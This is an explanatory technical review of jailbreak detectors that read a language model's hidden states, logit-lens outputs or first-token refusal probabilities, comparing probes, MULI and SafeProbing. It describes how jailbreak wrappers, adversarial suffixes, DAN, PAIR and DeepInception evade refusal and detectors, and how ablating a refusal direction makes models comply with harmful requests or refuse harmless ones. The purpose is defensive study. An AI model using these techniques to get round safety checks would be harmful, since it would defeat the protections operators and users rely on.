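# Detecting jailbreak prompts from a language model's hidden states, compared with the logit lens and first-token probabilities

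## Background: from a prompt to the first word of the reply

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them further to refuse certain requests, such as a request for a phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get such a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an attack by the system's own user that aims "to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Jailbreak detectors try to catch these prompts, if possible before the model has answered. They differ mainly in whether they use the reply, the probabilities of its first word, or the numbers the model computes to get those probabilities.

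As a harmless example of a jailbreak, suppose a cinema trains its chatbot never to give away the ending of a film. When a visitor asks who the murderer is, the chatbot declines. The visitor then writes that the chatbot is a retired projectionist whose grandchild cannot sleep, and that only the last ten minutes of the film, told as a bedtime story, will help. The chatbot tells the story and names the murderer. The request is the same, but the visitor has surrounded it with details about a projectionist and a grandchild. These details are the wrapper, the text that a jailbreak puts around a request.

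NIST lists several kinds of wrapper, including role-play, instructions that forbid the model to refuse, encodings such as base64, and translation into less common languages. Some attackers use a search program that tries strings of characters and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its reply with a word like "Sure". These attacks target the first word of the reply, which one family of detectors also examines.

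### The path through the model

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In the textbook's example, "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. The model then uses each number to look up a row in a large table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. The model also uses each token's position in the sequence, since word order matters.

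These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer does two things at every token position. An attention step brings in information from other positions, giving more weight to the ones that matter for this token. A feed-forward step, which is a small neural network, then works on each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there. In notation close to that of He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, and leaving out some rescaling inside the layers:

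$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for token position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The terms $a$ and $m$ are what attention and the feed-forward step add in that layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so it produces about 131,000 hidden-state numbers per token position across its layers.

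Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the hidden state of the fifth token can reflect the first four but not the sixth. Only the final prompt position, the last one before the reply begins, can draw on the whole prompt, which is why most detectors use the hidden state there. In a chat system, the token at that position usually does not come from the user, because the software puts the user's text inside a template ending with marker tokens that open the model's turn. "The last token" can therefore mean the last token the user typed or the last token of the template. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read both positions and found different information at each. "Final prompt position" here means the end of the template.

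To choose the first reply token, the model takes the hidden state at the final prompt position after the last layer. It applies a final normalisation, which brings the numbers onto a standard scale, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. That matrix has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of logits, one raw score $u_k$ per token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

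$$u = \mathrm{Norm}(h_N^{L})\,W_U \qquad\qquad p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

$N$ is the final prompt position and $L$ is the last layer. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "Sure", 3 for "Sorry" and 1 for "I", their probabilities would be about 71%, 26% and 3%. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to these probabilities. If it picks the most probable one, the reply starts with "Sure", and a reader can't tell from the reply that "Sorry" had a probability of 26%. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next one.

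### Four places where a detector can read

The reply text comes at the end of this process. A detector that classifies this text needs no access to the inside of the model, and its result is based on what the model actually wrote. However, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toxicity Detection for Free* that a service that shows its replies as they are produced may already have displayed the harmful text by the time a check of the full reply finishes.

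A detector can be applied earlier, to the logits of the first reply token, a method called first-token probing. At that point the model has processed the entire prompt but hasn't written anything, so the operator can still stop the reply. Reading the logits takes almost no extra computation because the model produces them anyway. Some commercial services return token probabilities along with the text, so outsiders can also use the method, at least in part.

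The hidden states of the middle layers are not meant to produce output directly, but they have the same length as the last one, so a researcher can also send them through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. This method, called the logit lens, gives a ranking of tokens for each layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction if later layers added nothing more, and places it as a level between the hidden states and the final logits.

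The last option is to use the hidden states directly. Each hidden state is a list of 4,096 unlabelled numbers, and nobody can recognise a jailbreak by looking at them, so the detector has to learn from examples which combinations matter. It can use hidden states from one layer or several. It also needs access to the model's internals, which the company running the model and anyone who downloads an open model have, but a customer who only sends prompts over the internet doesn't.

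### Four things a detector can look for

The choice of what a detector should look for is separate from the choice of where to read, though the two are easy to confuse. A detector may look for a harmful request, however the user phrases it, or for a jailbreak wrapper, whatever request it contains. It may also try to predict whether the model is about to refuse, or whether a jailbreak will succeed, meaning that the model will give the harmful help.

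Four example prompts show how these targets differ. The first asks outright for a phishing email, and the model refuses. The second asks the model to play a ship's cook in 1750 and say what is for breakfast. The third hides the phishing request in a story, but the model detects the request and refuses. The fourth hides it in a better story, and the model writes the email.

| Prompt | Harmful request | Wrapper | Coming refusal | Successful jailbreak |
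|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful question | yes | no | yes | no |
| Harmless role-play | no | in form only | no | no |
| Failed jailbreak | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Successful jailbreak | yes | yes | no | yes |

A detector of coming refusals flags the plain question and the failed jailbreak but misses the successful jailbreak, the only prompt that does damage. A wrapper detector may well flag the ship's cook prompt. A detector of harmful requests flags all three phishing prompts, which suits an operator who wants to block them all, but the model would have refused two of them anyway. Flagging harmful requests that the model does not refuse singles out the successful jailbreak. It would also flag a plain harmful question that a poorly trained model answers, which is a failure of the model but not a jailbreak.

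Some researchers already keep the targets separate. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, scores the moderation of harmful content and the detection of jailbreaks as two tasks. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a moderation model that predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. They show why the third prediction is necessary with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A helpful answer and a needless refusal are equally harmless, so a harm check on the reply cannot tell them apart. Their training data also contains 15,750 harmless prompts rewritten with real jailbreak tactics, so a classifier trained on it cannot do well by treating every jailbreak wrapper as proof of harm.

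Other test sets mix jailbreaks with other toxic prompts. ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts that many detector papers use, has 362 toxic prompts in its test portion, and Hu and colleagues count only 91 of them as jailbreaks. A detector could miss all 91 jailbreaks and still catch about three quarters of the toxic prompts.

Success is the hardest of the four to label, because someone has to decide whether the reply really helps. When Rao and colleagues had three people judge each item, their agreement was 0.72 for refusals but only 0.50 for harmful replies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic judges add further errors. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark matched human labels on 85.5% of a set of mostly ambiguous replies, but people agreed with only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successful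 jailbreaks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked 40 replies that another automatic judge had marked as harmful and found that 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm. They therefore present their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the amount of harm prevented, which is also the right way to read most of the numbers in this field.

### Probes and their scores

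The usual tool for reading raw hidden states is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. They collect prompts with known labels, run each one through the model, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. Then they fit the classifier to the saved vectors. The most common choice is logistic regression, which gives every number in the hidden state a weight and adds up the result:

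$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b \qquad\qquad P(\text{attack}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until labelled attacks get high probabilities and harmless prompts get low ones. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 values to learn, compared with billions in the model. Tehabsim and colleagues trained one such probe on 800 malicious and 800 harmless prompts. They picked the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the prompts and testing on the remaining fifth. The labels only loosely determine which of the four targets the probe learns to detect, because it can fit the training prompts equally well using anything that correlates with the label, such as length or style.

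A probe, like most detectors, produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a prompt is flagged. One way is to score a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that a fixed share of them, say 1%, scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of attacks the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

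AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless prompts score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. But an operator who can accept no false alarms can flag only prompts that score above 0.7, which catches one attack in three.

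The gap between the two measures can be far wider than that. If every attack in a family scores above 92% of harmless prompts and below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows 5% false positives catches none of the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found almost exactly this when they tested a detector that compares a prompt's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. Against one family of attacks that add a suffix to the request, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.918 on Meta's Llama 3. At 5% false positives, it caught one attack prompt out of 500. On the older Llama 2, it caught 11% of the attacks in the same family at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

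### When attacks are rare

Low false positive rates matter because most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it. If 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a 1% false positive rate will flag 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts. Only about 8% of the prompts it flags are attacks.

| False positive rate | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
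|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |

The rate of one attack per thousand prompts is an assumption, and rates on real services will differ. Axelsson (1999) described the same problem for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, arguing in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. For jailbreaks, *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports a word-frequency detector with an AUROC of 0.670 on data where about 2% of cases were positive. Its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold moves, was 0.051, compared with about 0.02 for guessing.

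The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens when a prompt is flagged. If the user is blocked outright, Hu and colleagues consider even 5% unacceptable and suggest 0.1% as a more realistic limit. Tehabsim and colleagues use 1% as their strict setting. Rates this low are also hard to measure. The ToxicChat test set has 4,721 harmless prompts, so a rate of 0.1% means four or five false positives, and a rate of 0.01%, which Hu and colleagues also report, allows none.

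## The argument for reading hidden states

A detector that reads hidden states is more trouble to build than one that reads the reply. Besides access to the model's internals, it needs fresh training for every model, because hidden states differ from one model to the next. The argument that this is worth the trouble has four premises:

1. The hidden states separate harmful prompts from harmless ones before the model writes anything.
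2. A jailbreak changes the model's behaviour more than it removes this information.
3. A small classifier can read the information.
4. Reading it before the reply is worth more than judging the reply.

Plain harmful prompts are easy to tell from harmless ones. Most of the dispute is about how much of that difference remains after an attacker adds a jailbreak wrapper.

### Separating harmful from harmless prompts

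Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, looked for a difference between harmful and ordinary questions in the hidden states of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the harmful questions from three public benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the ordinary ones. For every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the hidden state at the final prompt position. One was a support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary between groups of vectors, and the other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 units. Before the first layer, both did little better than guessing. After the first layer, their accuracy approached 80%, and within a few more layers it passed 95%.

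Base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants, gave about the same results as the chat versions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn which requests are unethical from ordinary text, and that safety training only connects this knowledge to a refusal.

Differences in style could explain some of the classifiers' accuracy, because the harmful and harmless questions came from different sources. Zhou and colleagues cite the chance-level result before the first layer as proof that their classifiers cannot overfit, but that check rules out very little. Before the first layer, the vector at the final prompt position depends only on the token there, and in a chat template that token is the same for every prompt. In a later test with three classes, the support vector machine scored exactly 0.313 at this stage on all ten models, as expected if its input was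 the same for every prompt.

*JailbreakLens* (He et al.) paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject, which made the two harder to tell apart. For example, GPT-4 turned "how to steal personal information" into "how to protect personal information". Three types of probe still distinguished them with about 99% accuracy from around layer 10 of 32 in Meta's Llama 2 7B. The subject of the prompts can't explain that accuracy, but single words such as "steal" might.

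*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) covers eight models, including base models, "abliterated" models that no longer refuse, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In Mamba, the separation between jailbreaks and harmless prompts appears early and grows from layer to layer.

### From the early layers to a refusal

Base models separate harmful from harmless prompts without any training in refusal, so separation alone cannot make a chat model refuse. Using the logit lens, Zhou and colleagues found that the first few layers of the chat version of Llama 2 7B decoded into meaningless tokens. Between layers 16 and 24, harmless prompts gave positive words, such as "glad" or "good", and harmful prompts gave negative ones, such as "sorry" or "unsafe". Later layers turned these into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. The base model produced neutral tokens, such as "answer", for both kinds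 of prompt.

They also measured how uniform these words were across harmful prompts. For each prompt they listed the five top tokens at a given layer. They then picked the five tokens that appeared on the most lists and averaged the share of lists that contained each one:

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t \in T_\ell}\frac{f_\ell(t)}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of prompts, $T_\ell$ is the set of the five most common tokens at layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell(t)$ is the number of lists that contain token $t$. The chat version of Llama 2 13B had an average score of 0.81 over eight middle layers, and jailbreaks succeeded against it about 1% of the time. Vicuna 7B, a chat model that other developers built from Llama, averaged 0.25, and jailbreaks succeeded 65% of the time. Across seven models, the correlation between this score and jailbreak success was −0.81. For plain harmful prompts, the correlation was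 −0.52, which could easily be chance with only seven models.

On jailbreak prompts, positive words and answer tokens such as "Step" and "Sure" appeared in the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues infer that a jailbreak doesn't change the early separation of harmful from harmless prompts, but breaks the later link between that separation and refusal. To imitate this, they replaced a harmful prompt's hidden state with a harmless prompt's, at the final prompt position in layer 23, while the model chose its first token. The share of harmful prompts that the model answered rose from 11% to 79% for Vicuna 7B, from 0.2% to 24% for Llama 3 8B, and only from 0% to 1.7% for Llama 2 7B. This suggests that in some models this hidden state largely determines whether the model complies. But the replacement overwrites everything the state held, and a real jailbreak may work differently.

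Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a more precise way to switch refusal on and off. They averaged the hidden states of 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this vector for every layer and every template token after the user's text, and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour. To erase its direction from a hidden state $h$, they subtracted the part of $h$ that points the same way:

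$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h)$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The experiments covered 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction at all layers and positions made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding $r$ made them refuse harmless ones. With $r$ added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. These interventions provide causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, which a probe's accuracy cannot provide.

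Later work found more than one direction for refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several that drive refusal independently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and reported a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over a missing ability or an unclear request. However, pushing hidden states along any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between rightful and needless refusals.

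### What a jailbreak does to the hidden states

Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from the hidden states at chat template tokens, which most detectors also use. An attack that weakens refusal can therefore also change the detector's input.

Arditi and colleagues saw this happen with an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, a small model from Alibaba. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix left the refusal direction strong, while the adversarial one reduced it to about the level of harmless prompts. The eight attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the adversarial suffix. The experiment covered only one suffix and one model. The researchers also say the meaning of the direction is unclear,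 and it could stand for harm or danger as well as refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found evidence that hidden states represent harmfulness separately from refusal. When a model wrongly accepted harmful instructions, their hidden states at the last token of the user's message resembled those of other harmful instructions, but at the end of the template they resembled those of instructions the model accepts. Some jailbreaks also reduced the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong.

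Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harm and refusal signals do different things by adding a question to harmless instructions. The question asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model could answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is an answer, not a refusal, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal in this test. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model more likely to output the words it uses to refuse.

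Zhou and colleagues go further and claim that jailbreaks are unlikely to disturb the early recognition of harm at all. They built jailbreaks with three methods: GCG searches for a suffix, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and DeepInception places the request inside nested stories. Within the first six layers of every model, their classifiers sorted prompts into jailbreaks, plain harmful prompts and harmless prompts with at least 97% accuracy. But the training data labelled jailbreaks as their own class, so the classifiers could have learned to recognise the text around a harmful request without detecting the harm in the request itself.

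*JailbreakScope*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by He, Wang and colleagues, tries the harder version of this test. It criticises earlier studies for covering only a few classic attacks, and tests seven attacks on five models. The paper is an expanded version of the same team's *JailbreakLens* with largely the same experiments, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

On Llama 2 7B, probes trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts rated DeepInception jailbreaks as safe at every layer. They did the same with ReNeLLM, which hides a request in a task such as filling in a table, and CodeChameleon, which turns it into code completion. They rated AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as safe in roughly the first ten layers but harmful by the last. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. On the same chat model, a classifier identifies DeepInception prompts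 almost perfectly if it was trained on them, but otherwise classifies them as harmless.

That does not prove that the information about harm is gone. A safety-trained model refuses nearly all plain harmful prompts, so a probe trained on them may learn to predict refusal instead of harm. Such a probe could miss a successful jailbreak, which prevents refusal, even if the hidden states still contain information about harm. When He and colleagues decoded the directions their probes had learned into words, two of the three probe types gave "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" at the other. They take this as confirmation that the probes found a concept of safety, but it fits at least as well with probes that predict refusal.

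He and colleagues also found one attention head in Llama 2 7B that contributes most to refusals and another that contributes most to compliant answers. They conclude that every attack weakens the refusal head and strengthens the compliance head, but their measurements vary by attack. DeepInception cut the refusal head to 10% of its usual activity on harmful prompts, while GCG and PAIR left it almost unchanged and mainly raised the compliance head's activity. An attack can apparently outweigh a refusal signal without removing it, so a detector could still read that signal.

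In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to compute a harm direction at the last token of the user's text and a separate refusal direction at the end of the template. They then measured how strongly each direction appeared in a late layer for successful jailbreaks from three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
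| DAN (a persona for the model to adopt) | strong | weak |
| PAIR (a reworded request) | weak | strong |
| CodeAttack (a request in the form of code) | weak | weak |

DAN prompts fit the second premise. CodeAttack prompts do not, at least for a detector that relies on these two directions, because they look much like harmless prompts. PAIR is puzzling because the refusal signal was strong in prompts that the model went on to answer. The Llama 2 results of He and colleagues suggest an explanation. For some PAIR prompts, refusal words ranked highest through the last layer, and models sometimes open with a refusal and then give the harmful help anyway.

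Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, which cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 4.7. This suggests that the model already had usable information about harm before this training. But the training also included direct practice in refusing, so the coupling may not explain the whole reduction.

The second premise therefore holds for only some attacks. It also depends on which token's hidden state the detector reads. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes at the final prompt token catch plain harmful requests but miss many of the same requests when they are wrapped in a jailbreak prompt.

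### Reading the information with a small classifier

When the information is present, a very simple classifier can usually extract it, though not always from the earliest layers. In the three-class test by Zhou and colleagues, the support vector machine reached only 39% on Mistral 7B after the first layer, but 98% after the fourth. The small neural network reached 98% after the first layer, so the information was already there, but a few more layers had to process it before a flat boundary could separate the classes.

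Latent Guard, a detector built by Zhao and colleagues, classifies a prompt by whether its hidden state is closer to those of harmful or harmless instructions. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model with 8 billion parameters. This comparison is among the most favourable to Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues describe as competitive with Llama Guard 3 overall.

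A probe can also find information that the model never uses. He and colleagues note that their probes' high accuracy shows that the prompts are separable, but doesn't show that the model relies on the difference when it refuses. The base models in Zhou and colleagues' experiments are a clear example. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal stayed largely the same after they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

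Whether the model uses the information in its hidden states matters less for a detector than for a theory of how models work. The detector only needs the information to be present when an attack arrives. Unused information may even be better, because an attacker who wants the model to comply must weaken the signals that lead to refusal but has no reason to change one that doesn't affect it. This advantage disappears once attackers know about the detector, because they can then change the unused signal without making the model less likely to comply.

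Information that the model needs for its answer would be harder to remove. To write a phishing email, the model has to encode that the user wants one. But a detector that relied on this would also tend to flag a worried employee's question about how phishing emails work.

### Before the reply or during it

A detector that reads the prompt can stop an attack before the model starts to reply, which also saves the compute needed to generate the reply. But you have to read the reply to know whether the model gave harmful help.

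Some attacks become detectable only once the model starts replying. Chua and colleagues repeated their measurements on the first 32 tokens of the replies. Replies to DAN and PAIR now showed strong harm and refusal signals, like other harmful replies. Replies to CodeAttack also differed from harmless replies, but less strongly. The refusal signal came too late to stop the model.

He and colleagues followed one AutoDAN attack on Llama 2 7B token by token. The refusal head was active at first and the model produced an apology, but then the activity faded and the model began to comply. A detector for successful jailbreaks that reads only the final prompt position could wrongly classify this attack as a failed one.

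It is also possible to check the reply while the model is still writing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, start from the observation that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after harmful text. Their method, SafeProbing, picks a random 20% of the steps at which the model adds a token. At each of these, it appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished reply and measures how likely a model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The score is the average loss over the tokens $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of that phrase:

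$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i \mid \text{all text before } d_i)$$

A low loss means the warning fits what the model has just written. If the loss falls below 2.0, equivalent to a probability of about 14% per token, the software stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal. The original model writes the reply, and a lightly fine-tuned copy checks it. SafeProbing reads token probabilities, but a hidden-state probe could run at the same points.

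On Qwen2.5 7B, SafeProbing raised the share of attack prompts that ended in a safe reply, averaged over seven attacks, from 31.0% without a defence to 95.1%. Backtranslation, the best of seven other defences on that model, reached 85.5%. On Mistral 7B, SafeProbing raised the share from 12.3% to 98.2%, and the best other defence reached 93.6%. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to steal a car in a video game. SafeProbing wrongly stopped 18 of the replies to these questions on Qwen and 11 on Mistral, while Backtranslation wrongly stopped 37 on Qwen and 57 on Mistral.

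On Qwen, a single check after the reply was finished raised the share of safe outcomes against AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN, only from 26.7% to 28.8%. Checking at 5% of the steps raised it to 93.1%. On Mistral, a single check at the end brought the share to 86.9%. The signal is strongest right after a harmful passage and weakens as the reply continues.

This is a reason to run this particular check before the reply is finished. It is only weak evidence against other ways of judging a finished reply, and the experiment itself used Llama Guard 3's classifications of the replies to determine which outcomes counted as safe. The experiment also does not settle the fourth premise, because none of the rival defences was a hidden-state probe on the prompt, so the results don't show how many of these attacks such a probe would have caught before the first token.

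He and colleagues propose checking a probe, along with the refusal and compliance heads, before the first token and again at every step of the reply. The later checks could still catch an attack like CodeAttack, which leaves little trace in the prompt.

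## Detecting jailbreaks from the first-token probabilities

Most detectors that use first-token probabilities assume that safety training still affects those probabilities when it fails to prevent a jailbreak. For example, a jailbroken model may begin its reply with "Sure" even though it gave "Sorry" a probability of 26%. For a harmless question, such as one about breakfast, the probability of "Sorry" would be close to zero.

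Hu and colleagues built a detector called MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection) on this idea. They started with a direct but slow way to measure a model's tendency to refuse, then looked for faster substitutes.

### From a refusal rate to a single logit

For each prompt $x$, they had Llama 2 write 100 replies and counted how many, $n(x)$, opened with a typical refusal phrase. The refusal rate is that count as a share of all the replies:

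$$\mathrm{PoR}(x) = \frac{n(x)}{100}$$

With the best threshold, this refusal rate correctly classified 80.5% of 200 ToxicChat prompts, of which 100 were harmless and 100 toxic. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught no toxic prompts. Llama 2 apparently refused some harmless prompts all 100 times, so no toxic prompt could score higher. Generating 100 replies to every prompt would also be far too slow for a real service.

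The cheaper substitute is the probability that the reply starts with a refusal word. For a set $R$ of such words, it is the sum of their first-token probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PoRT}(x) = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

Hu and colleagues found that the first-token probability of "Sorry" alone was enough to reproduce most of the slow method's decisions. When they set each method's threshold at its median score, the two methods agreed on 86% of the prompts. Hu and colleagues then switched from probabilities to raw logits, which worked better, and compared three words.

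| Score | Accuracy | Caught at 10% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate over 100 replies | 80.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 81.0% | 30% | 9% |
| Logit of "Cannot" | 75.5% | 45% | 13% |
| Logit of "I" | 78.5% | 47% | 31% |

The last column is very rough, because 1% of 100 harmless prompts is a single false alarm.

"I" catches the most because many refusals begin with it. On Llama 3 8B, *SDialog* (2025) reports an average first-token probability of 0.95 for "I" after harmful requests. After harmless requests, "Here" had the highest average, at 0.26. But a model can also begin a helpful answer with "I". In ten refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined, "sorry" was the third token, and the word that declined the request, such as "cannot", began at the seventh. A detector that reads only the first token therefore misses the later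 words that make the refusal clear.

A model's tendency to refuse can also change a great deal without any visible refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared 658 prompts with rewritten versions that drew no detected refusal from the same model. Rewriting raised the probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." in 99.7% of the pairs, typically by a factor of about ten million, but the sentence's typical probability after rewriting was still only about one in 4,300.

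### A weight for every token

Someone still has to choose the refusal words. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) names this as a drawback of methods that add up the probabilities of listed tokens. MULI avoids it by giving every token in the vocabulary its own weight, which for Llama 2 means more than 30,000 weights. The detector first converts each probability to log-odds and then applies logistic regression:

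$$z_k = \mathrm{Std}\!\left(\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\right) \qquad\qquad s(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

Std rescales the values using the mean and standard deviation of the training prompts. The logarithm matters because nearly all tokens have probabilities close to zero. If a refusal word's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the absolute change is tiny, but the log-odds rise by about 7. When Hu and colleagues trained the same classifier on plain probabilities, the share of toxic prompts it caught at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 42.5% to 0.3%.

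With so many weights and only 5,082 training prompts, the classifier could easily memorise its examples. The training objective therefore includes a penalty on the weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{(x,y)} \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(s(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a toxic prompt and 0 for a harmless one, $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) grows as that probability moves away from the correct label. The second term, with $\lambda$ set to 0.001, pushes most weights towards zero, which makes the regression "sparse".

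Only some of the tokens that keep large weights are the expected ones. After training on ToxicChat, "Unable" and "Cannot" were among the 1% of tokens that pointed most strongly to a toxic prompt, but "Sorry" had a weight close to zero, lower than that of about 80% of tokens. After training on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of user prompts, "Sorry" was in the top 3%.

### How many of the toxic prompts were jailbreaks?

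Hu and colleagues used the ToxicChat test set to compare MULI with two separate moderation systems, Meta's original Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows the share of toxic prompts each detector caught.

| Detector | At 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 70.7% | 34.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard | 90.9% | 49.7% | 5.25% |
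| OpenAI moderation service | 86.2% | 39.0% | 6.1% |

MULI's lead is largest at the strict settings that matter most to an operator. But only 91 of the 362 toxic prompts are jailbreaks. At the 0.1% setting MULI caught 154 prompts, all of which could have been among the 271 that are not jailbreaks. At the 1% setting it missed 68 prompts, so it must have caught at least 23 jailbreaks, and at 10% at least 85.

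The true numbers are probably higher than these minimums, but the errors Hu and colleagues examined are somewhat concerning. The lowest-scoring toxic prompts included inconspicuous jailbreak attempts and very long prompts with a little harmful content. One of them contained a long professional biography with an obscene insult in the middle, and asked only whether the names in two texts matched. Such a prompt contains little that would make the model start with a refusal. The highest-scoring false alarms included "Tell me something risque".

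On LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has fewer borderline cases, MULI caught 66.9% of toxic prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 63.7% for OpenAI's service and 7.3% for Llama Guard. MULI's figure depends on training and testing with the same collection. When Hu and colleagues trained it on ToxicChat instead, it caught 31.3% on LMSYS-Chat-1M, less than half as much and well below OpenAI's service. The loss was smaller on ToxicChat, where training on LMSYS-Chat-1M lowered the rate from 42.5% to 33.4%. Hu and colleagues describe the results across collections as slightly inferior, which understates the drop on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

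With only nine harmless prompts and one toxic one as training data, MULI caught 13.8% of toxic prompts at the 0.1% setting, more than either moderation system did in 2024. Meta has since replaced the version of Llama Guard tested, so the comparison is mainly historical.

### Does the model need safety training?

MULI's quality varies widely with the model that supplies the logits. At 0.1% false positives, the version based on Llama 2 7B caught 43.9% of toxic prompts, while one based on a quantised copy of the same model, which stores its weights in fewer bits to save memory, caught 18.2%. At 0.01% false positives, the share caught fell from 27.4% to 0.6% with the quantised copy. Overall accuracy dropped only from 97.9% to 96.5%, so an operator who checked accuracy alone would hardly notice the drop in detection.

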